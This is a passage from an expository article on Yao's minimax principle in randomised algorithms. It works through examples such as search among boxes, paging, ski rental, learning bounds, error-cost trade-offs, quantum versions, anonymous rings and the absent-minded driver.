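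We can also use the equality, but not the inequality, to prove that good randomised methods exist. Suppose that for every distribution over graphs on ten points, some deterministic algorithm, possibly a different one for each distribution, tests a property with at most 30 checks on average. The lower value is then at most 30. By the equality, the upper value is too, so some single randomised algorithm needs at most 30 expected checks on every such graph. The argument doesn't identify that algorithm.

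### A best reply is not always a minimax predictor

Although the two sides of the equality are the same number, the same predictor need not achieve both. The best deterministic predictor for the hard distribution can have a worst-case risk greater than the value.

The hospital example shows the mistake. Under the hard distribution, which gives the first hospital probability 5/9, A and B both have an average loss of 7/15, the value of the game. Both are best replies to that distribution, but neither is a minimax predictor, because the worst-case risk is 0.8 for A alone and 0.6 for B alone. Every mixture of the two also has an average loss of 7/15 and is a best reply, but only the mixture that uses A a third of the time has a risk of 7/15 in both hospitals.

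However precisely we estimate the hard distribution, minimising the average loss leads to A or B, both bad choices, or to a tie between them. If we give the first hospital a probability of 0.55, B is the only best reply. Its average loss is 0.465, very close to the value, but its worst-case risk is still 0.6. At 0.56, A is the only best reply, with an average loss of 0.464 and a worst-case risk of 0.8.

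Conversely, every deterministic predictor that a minimax mixture uses is a best reply to a hard distribution. Let q be a hard distribution and V the value. The mixture's risk is at most V on every case, so its average loss under q is at most V. That loss is a weighted average of the losses of the predictors in the mixture, each of which is at least V under q. Every predictor with positive weight must therefore have an average loss of exactly V, the lowest possible under q. The hard distribution thus limits which predictors a minimax mixture can use, but leaves open the proportions in which to mix them.

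Sometimes one of the best replies is itself a minimax predictor. In an example from Walzer, a mouse either goes for some cheese or stays in its hole, and a cat chooses whether to guard the cheese. The mouse gains 2 if it goes for the cheese and the cheese is unguarded, loses 4 if it meets the cat, and gets 0 if it stays in its hole. If the cat guards the cheese a third of the time, going for the cheese gives the mouse 1/3 × (−4) + 2/3 × 2 = 0 on average, the same as staying put. Both choices are then best replies, but only staying in the hole is minimax, because a mouse that always goes for the cheese can lose 4.

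If the cat guards the cheese more than a third of the time, the distribution is still hard, since the mouse can do no better than 0, but the hole is now the only best reply. Whenever a hard distribution has only one best reply, the minimax mixture must consist of that reply alone, so a single deterministic predictor achieves the value. In the hospital example there is only one hard distribution, and more than one predictor is a best reply to it.

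## Proving limits on randomised methods with the principle

To prove directly that no randomised method can do better than some loss b, you would have to find a bad case for every possible mixture. Yao's inequality lets you ignore the mixtures. A proof that uses it usually has four steps:

1. Choose a distribution over cases.
2. Show that every deterministic method, even one designed for that distribution, has an average loss of at least b.
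3. Conclude from the inequality that every randomised method has a risk of at least b on some case.
4. Look for a randomised method whose worst-case risk is b. If there is one, b is the value, and neither the distribution nor the method can be improved.

Most of the ingenuity goes into step 1. Step 2 is usually manageable because deterministic algorithms are easier to talk about, as Kesselheim points out in the lecture notes *Yao's Principle* (2020). Step 3 is the same in every proof.

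### One marked item among N

Suppose one of N closed boxes contains a prize, and the loss is the number of boxes opened, including the one with the prize. This is the same as the puzzle of the bolt and the nuts, except that opening the last box also counts, so a deterministic method may have to open all N.

For step 1, let every box be equally likely to hold the prize. Until a deterministic method finds the prize, every box it opens is empty, so its choices are fixed in advance. The method is therefore a list of boxes in a fixed order. The prize is equally likely to be at any place on the list, so the average loss is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, and opening a box twice only adds to it. By the inequality, every randomised method has an expected loss of at least (N + 1)/2 for some position of the prize. Opening the boxes in random order has exactly this expected loss, wherever the prize is.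 With four boxes, the value is 2.5, while the best deterministic method has a worst-case loss of 4.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use a version of the principle for methods with a limited number of looks. They prove that finding one marked item among n with probability 0.9, wherever the item is, takes at least 0.9n looks. Suppose a randomised method makes at most T looks and succeeds with this probability for every position. It then also does so when the position is random, so at least one of the deterministic methods it chooses among does too. That deterministic method checks a fixed list of at most T items, which contains a randomly placed item with probability at most T/n, so T is at least 0.9n. The bound can't be improved, because looking at a random 90% of the items is enough.

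Du and colleagues applied the result to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their program walks down a tree with H levels, choosing between two branches at each step, and only one of the 2^(H−1) end points has a reward. Each walk reveals whether one end point has the reward. Any program that reliably found the reward could also find a marked item among 2^(H−1) items, so it needs at least 0.9 × 2^(H−1) walks. With 21 levels, that is about 944,000. The bound holds even if the program is given the tree's whole layout. Many lower bounds are proved this way, by showing that a solution to the new task would also solve a task whose limit is already known.

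### How symmetry identifies the hard distribution

We could have predicted that the uniform distribution would be the hard one for the boxes, because the method opens the same number of boxes if we renumber them and its list in the same way.

Let q be any distribution over the boxes, and let v(q) be the lowest average loss that a deterministic method can have under q. Renumbering the boxes gives a new distribution with the same v, since each method can be renumbered too. Mixing all the renumbered copies of q in equal parts gives the uniform distribution. A method's average loss under this mixture is the average of its losses under the copies, and each of those losses is at least v(q). Therefore no distribution is harder than the uniform one.

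This argument, called symmetrisation, works whenever renaming can turn any case into any other without changing the losses. That is why equally likely orders were the right choice for sorting three numbers. To get a randomised method that matches the lower bound, we can take the best deterministic method for the uniform distribution and randomly shuffle the names before running it. Its risk on every case then equals the deterministic method's average loss under the uniform distribution.

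If renaming connects only some of the cases, symmetry lets us give those cases equal probability, but it doesn't determine how much probability to give the others.

### Learning labels from examples

Suppose there are d points, each with a true label of 0 or 1, and any of the 2^d labellings may be the true one. A learning method receives m points, drawn uniformly at random with replacement, and their labels. It must then predict the label of one more point drawn the same way. The case is the true labelling, and the risk is the probability of a wrong prediction.

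Swapping 0 and 1 at any point turns one labelling into another without changing the task. By symmetrisation, all 2^d labellings should be equally likely, which is the same as flipping a fair coin for each point's label.

The new point is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/d)^m. When it is missing, its label is a coin flip that the method has learned nothing about, so any prediction is wrong half the time. Every deterministic method therefore has an average error of at least

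½ (1 − 1/d)^m.

With d = m = 10, this is half of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17. Every learning method, randomised or not, has an expected error of at least 0.17 on some labelling.

A method that stores the labels it has seen and flips a coin for any other point has exactly this error on every labelling. If it guessed 0 for those other points instead, its error would be about 0.35 when all the true labels are 1.

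To get the error below 0.05 with ten points, a method needs at least 22 examples, and in general about 2.3 per point. The VC dimension of a class of predictors, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every way. Du and colleagues recall the standard result that a bounded VC dimension is enough for learning efficiently from labelled examples. The coin-flip argument shows that a bounded VC dimension is also necessary, since the number of examples has to grow with the VC dimension d.

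### Replacing pages in a cache

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds k pages of data. A fault occurs when a program requests a page that isn't in the cache. The computer must then load the page and usually evict another. An online algorithm chooses which page to evict without knowing later requests.

The worst-case number of faults can't distinguish good algorithms from bad ones, because every algorithm faults every time if each request is for a new page. Researchers therefore compare an algorithm's faults with the fewest possible if the whole sequence were known in advance. An algorithm is c-competitive if, for some constant a, its expected number of faults on every sequence is at most c times the smallest possible number for that sequence, plus a. The smallest such c is its competitive ratio.

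Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan showed that the best deterministic ratio is k. With k + 1 pages, an opponent can always request the one page missing from the cache, so a deterministic algorithm faults on every request. An algorithm given the sequence in advance can evict the page whose next request is furthest away, and then faults at most once every k requests.

An opponent who can't see a randomised paging algorithm's coin flips doesn't know which page is missing from its cache. Karger and Lin (2004) apply Yao's principle in *6.854 Advanced Algorithms Lecture 18* by drawing each request uniformly at random from k + 1 pages. Whatever an online algorithm does, at least one of these pages is missing from its cache of k pages, so each request causes a fault with probability at least 1/(k + 1). The algorithm therefore faults, on average, at least once every k + 1 requests.

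With hindsight, the best choice is again to evict the page whose next request is furthest away. The next fault then comes only when all k pages other than the one just requested have been requested. The first of them takes (k + 1)/k requests on average, the next takes (k + 1)/(k − 1), and so on until the last takes k + 1. The total is (k + 1) × H_k, where

H_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

is the kth harmonic number, which is close to the natural logarithm of k. Dividing the two rates shows that every deterministic algorithm has, on average, at least H_k times as many faults as necessary in the long run. Karger and Lin stop at the order of magnitude, log k, but the exact count isn't any harder.

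For k = 4, H_k is about 2.08 and the deterministic ratio is 4. For k = 100, H_k is about 5.19 and the deterministic ratio is 100.

The matching method is the marking algorithm, which Amos Fiat and colleagues analysed in *Competitive Paging Algorithms*. It marks each page when a program requests it and evicts a random unmarked page when it needs room. When a request would mark a (k + 1)th page, the algorithm erases all the other marks and starts a new phase. With k + 1 pages in all, the first request of a phase is always a fault. The missing page is then equally likely to be any of the k unmarked pages, so the next request for an unmarked page is a fault with probability 1/k, the one after that with probability 1/(k − 1), and so on down to 1/2. Including the first fault, the expected number of faults per phase is H_k, while the best possible algorithm has at least one per phase in the long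 run.

The lower bound of H_k still holds when there are more than k + 1 pages, because the opponent can ignore the rest. The marking algorithm's guarantee rises to 2H_k, but *Online Min-Max Paging* (2022) credits Achlioptas and colleagues with an algorithm that reaches H_k.

Fiat and colleagues proved their lower bound without Yao's principle. Their opponent calculates the probability that each page is missing from a given algorithm's cache, and uses these probabilities to build a bad sequence for that algorithm. The random requests are bad for all algorithms at once.

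### Taking care with ratios

Yao's inequality is about average losses, and a competitive ratio compares two costs. Liu, Khuller and Tang (2026), in *Online Span Minimization for Flexible Uniform Jobs*, write out a proof for ratios. Let OPT(x) be the lowest possible cost on case x, and suppose that a randomised algorithm has an expected cost of at most c × OPT(x) on every case. Now draw the case at random and average both sides. The algorithm's average cost is at most c times the average of OPT. It is also at least the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm, by the usual exchange of averages. Therefore

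c ≥ (lowest average cost of any deterministic algorithm) / (average of OPT).

The bound is a ratio of two averages. Liu and colleagues also assume that the distribution covers finitely many cases, and that finitely many deterministic algorithms are enough to match or beat all the others on those cases.

*Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (Basiak, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the average of the ratios instead. This is also valid, because OPT(x) doesn't depend on the algorithm, so cost/OPT is itself a loss. The two forms can give different numbers for the same distribution. But if we divide each case's probability by its OPT and rescale, the average of ratios under the old distribution equals the ratio of averages under the new one, so neither form can prove a stronger bound than the other.

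For profit problems, averaging OPT/profit can give a false lower bound because the algorithm's profit is in the denominator. Suppose the best possible profit is 1 on each of two equally likely cases. Algorithm C earns 1 on the first case and 0.1 on the second, and algorithm D does the reverse. The average of OPT/profit is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 for both algorithms, which would wrongly rule out any randomised algorithm with a ratio below 5.5. Flipping a coin between C and D earns 0.55 on average in either case, a ratio of about 1.82. The correct calculation divides the average optimum by the average profit and gives 1/0.55, the same ratio that the coin flip achieves. *Randomized Two-Valued Bounded Delay Online Buffer Management* (2020) uses this ratio of averages.

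A distribution over short sequences can't rule out any ratio, because a large enough constant a in the definition would cover the whole cost. The version of the principle in *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future* therefore requires a family of distributions. For every ε and α, the family must include one under which every deterministic algorithm costs at least (c − ε) times the average optimum, plus α. Random page requests satisfy this, because the excess cost grows with the length of the sequence. *Time-Optimal k-Server* (2025) states a separate version for finite sets of cases. It applies to the strict ratio, which has no constant.

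### Hard distributions without a renaming of cases

In many problems, renaming can't turn one case into another. In the ski rental problem, renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs B, and nobody knows how many days the season will last. A deterministic method is a choice of how many days to rent before buying. Kesselheim looks for a distribution that makes all these methods cost the same on average. In that distribution, the season ends with probability 1/B after each day of skiing. Renting for one more day and then buying if the season continues costs 1 + (1 − 1/B) × B = B on average, the same as buying now.

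Every deterministic method then costs B on average, while the best choice in hindsight costs B × (1 − (1 − 1/B)^B) on average. The ratio of these two costs is about 1.54 for B = 10 and approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, as B grows. By Yao's principle, this ratio is a lower bound for randomised methods, and a known randomised algorithm matches it for every B.

Basiak and colleagues study a task in which a bidder must reach an unknown target with a series of increasing bids and pays for all of them. Doubling the target and the bids doesn't change the ratio of the total payment to the target. This suggests spreading the target's probability evenly over all doublings (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on), but no probability distribution can give equal weight to infinitely many intervals. They therefore cap the target at a large number U, and the bound approaches its limit as U grows.

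The best deterministic ratio for bidding is 4 and the best randomised ratio is e, about 2.72. Basiak and colleagues asked how much randomising helps a bidder who may never pay more than four times the target, whatever the random choices. They applied the principle to the deterministic methods that obey this limit and found that the expected ratio can't be lower than 2/ln 2, about 2.89. Doubling the bid each time from a random starting point between 1 and 2 achieves this ratio, so the bidder keeps most of the benefit of randomising.

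### True but weak bounds

As with the hospitals, a badly chosen distribution gives a weak bound. Suppose the prize is in the four boxes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The best deterministic method opens the likeliest boxes first, for an average loss of 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2. So every randomised method has an expected loss of at least 2 for at least one position of the prize. This bound is correct but lower than the value of the game, which is 2.5.

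The best reply to this distribution is unique. If no distribution were harder, that reply would be a minimax method, with a worst-case risk of 2. Its worst-case risk is 4, so we can conclude that a harder distribution must exist without knowing the value of the game.

More often, the warning sign is a gap between the bound and the best method anyone has found. In the label example, suppose that the opponent may also choose how often each point comes up. Symmetry justifies random labels, but it doesn't determine the best frequencies. With 10 points and 100 examples, equally frequent points give a bound of only 0.000013, because the sample almost certainly contains every point. But if nine of the points come up with probability 1/101 each and the tenth takes the rest, the method that remembers labels and otherwise flips a coin has an error of about 0.016 on every labelling, more than a thousand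 times the bound. No method can do better when these unequal points are given random labels, so the bound rises to 0.016.

Liu and colleagues analyse several distributions in this way. Their machine can run any number of one-hour jobs at once, and the cost is the time it is switched on. In their simplest distribution, one job must run from time 0 to 1, and another arrives at time 0.5 and can start at any point up to time 2. With probability one half, a third job must start at time 2. If an algorithm starts the flexible job as soon as it arrives, the cost is 1.5 without the third job and 2.5 with it, so 2 on average. If it waits until time 2, the cost is always 2. The best schedule chosen with hindsight costs 1.75 on average. This gives a lower bound on the competitive ratio of 2/1.75 = 8/7, or about 1.14, while their best algorithm guarantees only about 1.44.

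They then used many flexible jobs with staggered arrival times and deadlines, and repeated this setup over many rounds, with the next compulsory job arriving at a uniformly random time. Every deterministic algorithm worth considering now costs about 2 per round, compared with 1.5 for the best schedule in hindsight, which raises the bound to 4/3.

Although all these algorithms have the same cost, the distribution isn't the hardest possible. When Liu and colleagues moved some probability from the latest arrival times to the earliest one, the lowest cost of any algorithm fell from 2 to about 1.73 per round, and the hindsight cost fell by a larger proportion, from 1.5 to about 1.27. The bound therefore rose to (1 + √3)/2, about 1.366. When the loss is a ratio, a distribution that makes all methods cost the same isn't necessarily the hardest, because the distribution also changes the cost they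 are compared with.

The best ratio is therefore between 1.366 and 1.443, and Liu and colleagues could not close the gap. The lower bound may be weak because of the input distribution used to prove it. Abandoning a job and starting it again later never helps on these inputs, so the bound of 1.366 also holds for algorithms that may do so. In general, though, restarting lowers the best deterministic ratio from 2 to about 1.618, so inputs on which restarting helps might give a higher bound for algorithms that cannot restart.

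## Error probability, cost and the choice of hard distribution

A method that may give wrong answers has both an error probability and a cost, but each entry in a table of losses holds only one number. The form of Yao's equality therefore depends on whether we fix the error probability or the cost.

### Holding one of them fixed

Suppose that no algorithm may ever cost more than c. The rows of the table are then the deterministic algorithms within this limit, and an entry is 1 if the algorithm answers that case wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. If there are finitely many such algorithms, von Neumann's theorem applies as before, so the lowest worst-case error of a randomised algorithm within the limit exactly equals the lowest average error of a deterministic one under the hardest distribution.

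In *On Quantum Versions of the Yao Principle*, de Graaf and de Wolf derive from this the version that complexity theorists usually quote. Let R(ε) be the smallest cost limit at which some randomised algorithm errs with probability at most ε on every case. Let D(ε, q) be the smallest limit at which some deterministic algorithm errs with probability at most ε when the cases come from q. Then

R(ε) = max over q of D(ε, q).

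For example, suppose ten closed boxes are either all empty or contain a single prize, and the task is to say which. A randomised algorithm opens four boxes at random. If it finds no prize, it answers "prize" with probability 3/8. When the boxes are all empty, its error probability is therefore 3/8. When there is a prize, the algorithm misses it with probability 6/10 and then answers "empty" with probability 5/8, so its error probability is again 3/8.

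The matching hard distribution leaves all the boxes empty with probability 3/8 and otherwise puts the prize in a random box. A deterministic algorithm that opens four boxes has an average error of 3/8 if it answers "prize" when it finds nothing, and 5/8 × 6/10 = 3/8 if it answers "empty". So getting the error down to 1/3 takes at least five boxes. Five are enough if the algorithm answers "prize" with probability 1/3 when it finds nothing.

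We can also fix the error at zero and use the cost as the loss. Blais explains in his University of Waterloo notes that Yao originally proved this form. It is also exact, because a mixture that never errs contains only algorithms that never err.

Even on a known input distribution, a randomised algorithm can beat every deterministic one when it must minimise expected cost while keeping its error within a limit above zero. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and an algorithm can either look at it, at a cost of 1, or guess, at no cost. Looking half the time and guessing otherwise gives an error of 1/4 at an expected cost of 1/2. A deterministic algorithm with an error of at most 1/4 must always look, which costs 1. Always guessing has the lowest cost, but its error of 1/2 exceeds the limit. If the limit is replaced by a cost of 2 for a wrong answer, error and cost combine into a single loss.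 Looking and guessing then both have an expected loss of 1, so randomising gains nothing.

### Expected cost when errors are allowed

A weaker link to deterministic algorithms still holds. Suppose a randomised algorithm errs with probability at most ε and has an expected cost of at most C on every case. For any distribution q over the cases, each deterministic algorithm in its mixture has an average error and an average cost under q, and averaging these over the mixture gives at most ε and C.

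1. The members with an average error above 2ε have a total probability of at most one half. Otherwise they alone would push the mixture's average error above ε.
2. The remaining members therefore have a total probability of at least one half. If all of them cost more than 2C on average, they alone would push the mixture's average cost above C.
3. So some deterministic algorithm has an average error of at most 2ε and an average cost of at most 2C.

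Allenberg-Navony, Itai and Moran use this argument in *Average and Randomized Complexity of Distributed Problems* and credit the inequality to Yao. It agrees with his own statement, which *Yao's Minimax Principle on Monte Carlo Algorithms*, an answer on a question-and-answer site for computer scientists, gives in his 1977 notation. For any ε up to 1/2, the randomised cost at error ε is at least half the average cost that q forces on deterministic algorithms with error 2ε. (The proof in that answer has a gap, because it proves an inequality between errors and then substitutes costs for them.)

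The argument also works with factors other than two. If we allow ten times the error, the members within that limit have total probability at least 9/10, so one of them has cost at most 10C/9. This version is better when ε is tiny. Neither version helps if the enlarged error reaches 1/2 on a yes-or-no question, because guessing achieves that error at zero cost.

Allenberg-Navony and colleagues also report Yao's comparison between algorithms with a very small error probability and algorithms that never err. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, and a randomised algorithm errs on each with probability at most 1 in 10,000. A deterministic algorithm drawn from the mixture then errs on at least one case with probability at most 0.1, so the members that are always right have a total probability of at least 0.9. If the mixture's average cost is at most C, at least one of these members has an average cost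 of at most C/0.9.

If the error only has to stay below a constant such as 1/3, it makes little difference whether we limit the expected cost or the worst-case cost. Lecture notes from IIT Kanpur prove this by stopping the algorithm once it has made 100 times its expected number of queries and answering arbitrarily. The algorithm reaches this limit at most 1% of the time, so stopping it raises the error by at most 0.01. A majority vote over three runs then reduces an error of 0.343 to about 0.27.

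### Yao's open question

Yao had an exact equality for expected cost only at zero error, and he asked whether something similar holds when algorithms may err. Vereshchagin (1998) answered yes for decision trees in *Randomized Boolean decision trees*, though with some loss in the constants. Ben-David, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Randomised Composition and Small-Bias Minimax*, summarise what is known as

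D̄(ε) ≤ R̄(ε) ≤ 2 D̄(ε/2).

R̄(ε) is the lowest worst-case expected cost of an algorithm that errs with probability at most ε on every case. D̄(ε) is the lowest average cost of an algorithm with an average error of at most ε, under the distribution of cases that makes this cost highest. These algorithms may randomise, because deterministic ones can have a higher cost, as in the example of the coin under the cup.

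The proof of the right-hand inequality combines error and cost into one loss. Write D for D̄(ε/2), and let the loss on each case be error/ε + cost/(2D). Under any distribution, some algorithm has an average error of at most ε/2 and an average cost of at most D, so its average loss is at most 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. By von Neumann's theorem, some mixture of algorithms has an expected loss of at most 1 on every case. Neither term can exceed 1, so the mixture's error is at most ε and its expected cost is at most 2D on every case.

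Halving the error raises the cost only modestly when the error is 0.1, but can raise it greatly when the error is near 1/2. Suppose a string of 10,000 bits has either at least 5,100 ones or at most 4,900, and the task is to say which. Reading one random bit and answering accordingly gives an error of at most 0.49 at a cost of 1. Reducing the error to 0.245 takes hundreds of bits. At ε = 0.49, the inequality therefore gives an upper bound in the hundreds or more, although the actual cost is about 1.

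### When a method is barely better than guessing

Ben-David and colleagues proved that a better proof could not remove the trouble near 1/2. An algorithm has advantage g if it is right with probability (1 + g)/2, so guessing has advantage 0 and certainty has advantage 1. They constructed yes-or-no problems for which, at a small advantage, the worst-case expected cost exceeds what any single distribution can force by a factor that grows as a power of the input's length.

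The proof compares two ratios of cost to advantage, each minimised over algorithms. LR uses the algorithm's largest ratio of expected cost to advantage on any single case. ULR divides the algorithm's expected cost on its slowest case by its advantage on its least accurate case. ULR can be much larger, because an algorithm whose ratio is low on every case may be slow and accurate on some cases but quick and hardly better than guessing on others.

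Suppose we know the distribution of cases and want an average advantage of g. We can run the algorithm with the best LR with probability λ and otherwise guess, choosing λ so that the average advantage is exactly g. The average cost is then at most g × LR, whatever the distribution. However, an algorithm that must have an advantage of g on every case has an expected cost of at least g × ULR on its slowest case. In the problems that Ben-David and colleagues built, ULR is at least of order LR^(5/4). Ignoring constants, an LR of 10,000 would mean a ULR of at least 100,000.

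Choosing the right λ requires knowing the distribution, because λ depends on the algorithm's average advantage under it. An opponent can close the gap by using one distribution to measure the cost and another to measure the advantage. The highest ratio that such a pair of distributions can force is exactly ULR.

### Hard at one error level, easy at another

With a strict cost limit, the equality holds at every error level, but each level may need a different distribution. Under the distribution above, where all the boxes are empty 3/8 of the time, an algorithm must open five boxes to get its error down to 1/3. It can reach an error of 3/8 without opening any, by always answering "prize", but keeping the error to 3/8 on every input takes four boxes.

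A distribution under which the boxes are all empty half the time does better at every advantage g. Reaching that advantage under it takes about 10g boxes, compared with about 20g/(1 + g) in the worst case. That is about half the worst-case number when g is close to 0 and nearly all of it when g is close to 1, so this distribution is always within a factor of two of the hardest one.

The choice of hard distribution matters when an algorithm must solve many copies of a problem. Ronen Shaltiel pointed out that a hard distribution may produce a trivial case with some small probability, say 1%. An algorithm can then do slightly better than guessing with almost no work, and about 1% of the copies will be trivial. If we also know that all the copies have the same answer, then several hundred copies almost certainly include a trivial one, and finding it settles the rest.

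Ben-David and Blais (2023), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, proved that a single distribution can be hard at every level of advantage. Let f be a non-constant yes-or-no function on finitely many inputs, and let R(f) be the worst-case cost of computing it with an error of at most 1/3. Then there is a distribution under which, for every g, any algorithm with an average advantage of g has a cost of at least order g² × R(f). The distribution must make "yes" and "no" equally likely, because otherwise always giving the more common answer would have an advantage at no cost.

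The g² in the bound can't be improved to g. In the example with 10,000 bits, R(f) is of order 10,000, but reading a single bit already gives an advantage of 0.02. A bound of order g × R(f) would wrongly require about 200 bits, while g² × R(f) is about 4. For other problems the theorem is far from tight. To tell whether the number of ones in a string is odd, an algorithm gains no information about the answer until it has read every bit, so an advantage of 0.02 on 10,000 bits requires reading 200 bits in expectation. The theorem's bound need not match the number of bits required at each advantage, so it doesn't conflict with the failure at small advantages.

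### Ratios and scored forecasts

The proof uses a minimax theorem for ratios. Suppose that each algorithm has a cost and a score on every case, and let ρ be the lowest worst-case ratio of cost to score that any mixture of algorithms can achieve. Then there is a distribution over cases on which every algorithm's average cost is at least ρ times its average score. This bound holds whether the score is high or low, so the same distribution works for every score level.

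For finite tables, the result follows from von Neumann's theorem. The proof uses cost − ρ × score as the loss. By the definition of ρ, every mixture has a loss of at least zero on some case, so the upper value is at least zero. The theorem makes the lower value equal to the upper value, so some distribution gives every algorithm an average cost of at least ρ times its average score. Ben-David and Blais used Sion's theorem to prove a more general version that also covers infinite sets of algorithms.

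Using the advantage itself as the score would not be enough. In the example with 10,000 bits, reading one bit has a ratio of 1/0.02 = 50, which is nowhere near R(f). Ben-David and Blais instead had algorithms forecast, giving a probability p that the answer is "yes", and scored the forecasts by a rule related to a measure of distance between probability distributions called the Hellinger distance:

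- If the answer is "yes", the score is 1 − √((1 − p)/p).
- If the answer is "no", the score is 1 − √(p/(1 − p)).

A forecast of 1/2 scores 0. A forecast of 0.9 scores 2/3 if the answer is "yes" and −2 if it is "no", so its average score is 0.4 if the answer is "yes" 90% of the time. Any algorithm with an average advantage of g becomes a forecaster if it outputs (1 + g)/2 instead of "yes" and (1 − g)/2 instead of "no". Its average score is then 1 − √(1 − g²), which is at least g²/2.

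If one run has a score of s on a case, k runs can be combined into a forecast with a score of at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is about ks while ks is small. So 2/s runs are enough for a score above 0.85, whereas a majority vote takes about 1/g² runs to turn an advantage of g into a reliable answer. If a forecaster's ratio of cost to score were far below R(f), repeating it would compute f reliably at a cost far below R(f), which is impossible, so ρ must be at least of order R(f). The ratio theorem then gives a distribution under which the average cost is at least of order R(f) times the average score, and an advantage of g gives a score of at least g²/2.

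Reading one bit out of 10,000 gives a score of about 0.0002 and a ratio of about 5,000, which is of the same order as R(f).

Ben-David and Blais (2025) prove in *Direct Product Theorems for Randomized Query Complexity* that computing n copies of f, even with a success probability of only γⁿ, takes on the order of n times as many queries as computing one copy with success probability γ on the hardest distribution. With γ = 0.6 and ten copies, an algorithm that gets all ten right only about 0.6% of the time still needs on the order of ten times the queries. The theorem also covers γ very close to 1/2 or to 1, which an earlier theorem of Andrew Drucker's does not.

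### Quantum versions

A quantum algorithm's answer comes from a measurement whose result is usually random and, unlike coin flips, cannot be drawn in advance, so de Graaf and de Wolf had to choose what should replace a deterministic algorithm. In their strong version, the algorithm must give a fixed answer on every input, and the answer must be right on two thirds of the inputs, weighted by the distribution. Their weak version requires certainty only on the two thirds where the answer is right. In both versions, the lowest cost of a quantum algorithm that is right with probability 2/3 on every input is at most the cost that the hardest distribution forces. Lower-bound proofs need the other direction, which fails for the strong version. On a problem devised by Daniel Simon, ordinary quantum algorithms need of order n² queries, but some distribution forces algorithms with fixed answers to make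 at least of order 2^(n/8). The weak version holds up to a constant factor when f depends only on the number of ones in the input. Ben-David and Blais's theorem also has a quantum form, in which the lower bound is of order g times the worst-case quantum cost, up to logarithmic factors, instead of g² times.

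## The assumptions behind the principle, and cases where they fail

The proof of Yao's inequality treats a randomised method as a random choice from a set of deterministic methods, all of which the problem must allow. Some ordinary randomised methods don't meet this condition, and then even the easy half of the principle can fail. Quantum algorithms have a similar problem because the result of a measurement can't be drawn in advance, so they need their own version of the principle.

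### Identical processors on a ring

Suppose n processors form a ring, and each holds one bit. Every processor must find out whether all the bits are 1 (the logical AND). Processors can send messages only to their neighbours, and a message may take any length of time to arrive. The processors know n, but they have no names or numbers, and they all run the same program.

Attiya, Snir and Warmuth, in *Computing on an Anonymous Ring*, proved that every deterministic program for this task needs n(n − 1) messages in the worst case, and that the ring of all ones is a worst case. Most of the argument takes three steps:

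1. Suppose every message happens to take exactly one unit of time. What a processor knows after k units then depends only on the bits of processors at most k places away.
2. Compare the ring of all ones with a ring that has a single zero. The processor furthest from the zero must answer differently in the two rings, but it can't tell them apart until about n/2 units have passed.
3. If no processor sends a message in some unit of time, nothing can change afterwards and the computation is over. So at least one processor sends a message in every unit until then. In the ring of all ones, all the processors are in the same state, so if one of them sends a message, all n do.

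This gives about n²/2 messages, and a closer count gives n(n − 1). For a hundred processors that is 9,900.

Randomised programs can do much better by choosing a leader, which no deterministic program can do. Under a deterministic program, identical processors that start in the same state and receive the same messages stay in the same state. In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh let the processors flip coins. Their simplest version assumes a common clock. Each of the *a* remaining contenders becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, and every candidate sends a pebble round the ring so that everyone can count the candidates. A sole candidate becomes the leader, several candidates become the contenders for the next round, and if there are none, the same contenders try again. For large rings this takes about 2.44 rounds on average. Without a common clock, Itai and Rodeh's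 best method needs on the order of *n* log *n* bits on average. The leader can then send one bit round the ring to collect the AND and another to announce it, which adds only 2*n* bits.

Allenberg-Navony and colleagues used this example to show that Yao's inequality can fail. Under the distribution that puts all its probability on the ring of all ones, a deterministic program that must be correct on every ring sends at least on the order of n² bits on average. The randomised program sends on the order of n log n bits on every ring. If Yao's inequality held here, the randomised program would have to send at least on the order of n² bits on some ring.

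Each processor flips its own coins. If we fix the results in advance, the processors get different lists of results, so in effect they run different programs, which is not allowed. If we give them all the same list, they run the same program but always behave identically. The randomised program is therefore not a mixture of allowed deterministic programs.

Allenberg-Navony and colleagues proved that the inequality holds again if every processor has a different input, such as a serial number. They put one endless list of coin results into the program that all the processors run. The processor with number x takes its ith coin from position ½(x + i)(x + i + 1) + i on the list. Processor 3 reads positions 11, 17 and so on, and processor 5 reads positions 22, 30 and so on. No two processors read the same position, so their coins are independent. Drawing the list at random gives a mixture of allowed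 deterministic programs that behaves exactly like the original.

They used this result to extend lower bounds from deterministic to randomised programs. For example, even a randomised program needs at least on the order of n log n messages to find the largest serial number on a ring, provided that there are at least 2n³ possible serial numbers. Serial numbers also help deterministic programs, which can make the processor with the largest number the leader. Attiya and colleagues say this takes on the order of n log n messages, so on a ring with serial numbers a deterministic program can compute the AND with about as few messages as a randomised one.

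The repaired inequality guarantees that for each schedule of message delays, some deterministic program performs at least as well on average as the randomised one. Allenberg-Navony and colleagues left open whether a single deterministic program does so for all schedules. The order of "every" and "some" matters here, as it did in the hospital example.

### The absent-minded driver

A single decision maker can face the same problem. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must leave the motorway at the second exit to get home. The payoff is 4 for getting home, 0 for taking the first exit, which leads to a dangerous area, and 1 for driving past both exits, which leads to a motel. At an exit, the driver can't tell whether it is the first or the second, because they can't remember whether they have already passed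 one.

There are only two fixed plans. "Always exit" earns 0 and "always continue" earns 1, so a driver who picks one of these plans at random before setting off earns at most 1. But suppose the driver flips a coin at each exit and continues with probability p. The driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

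This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin earns 1.25.

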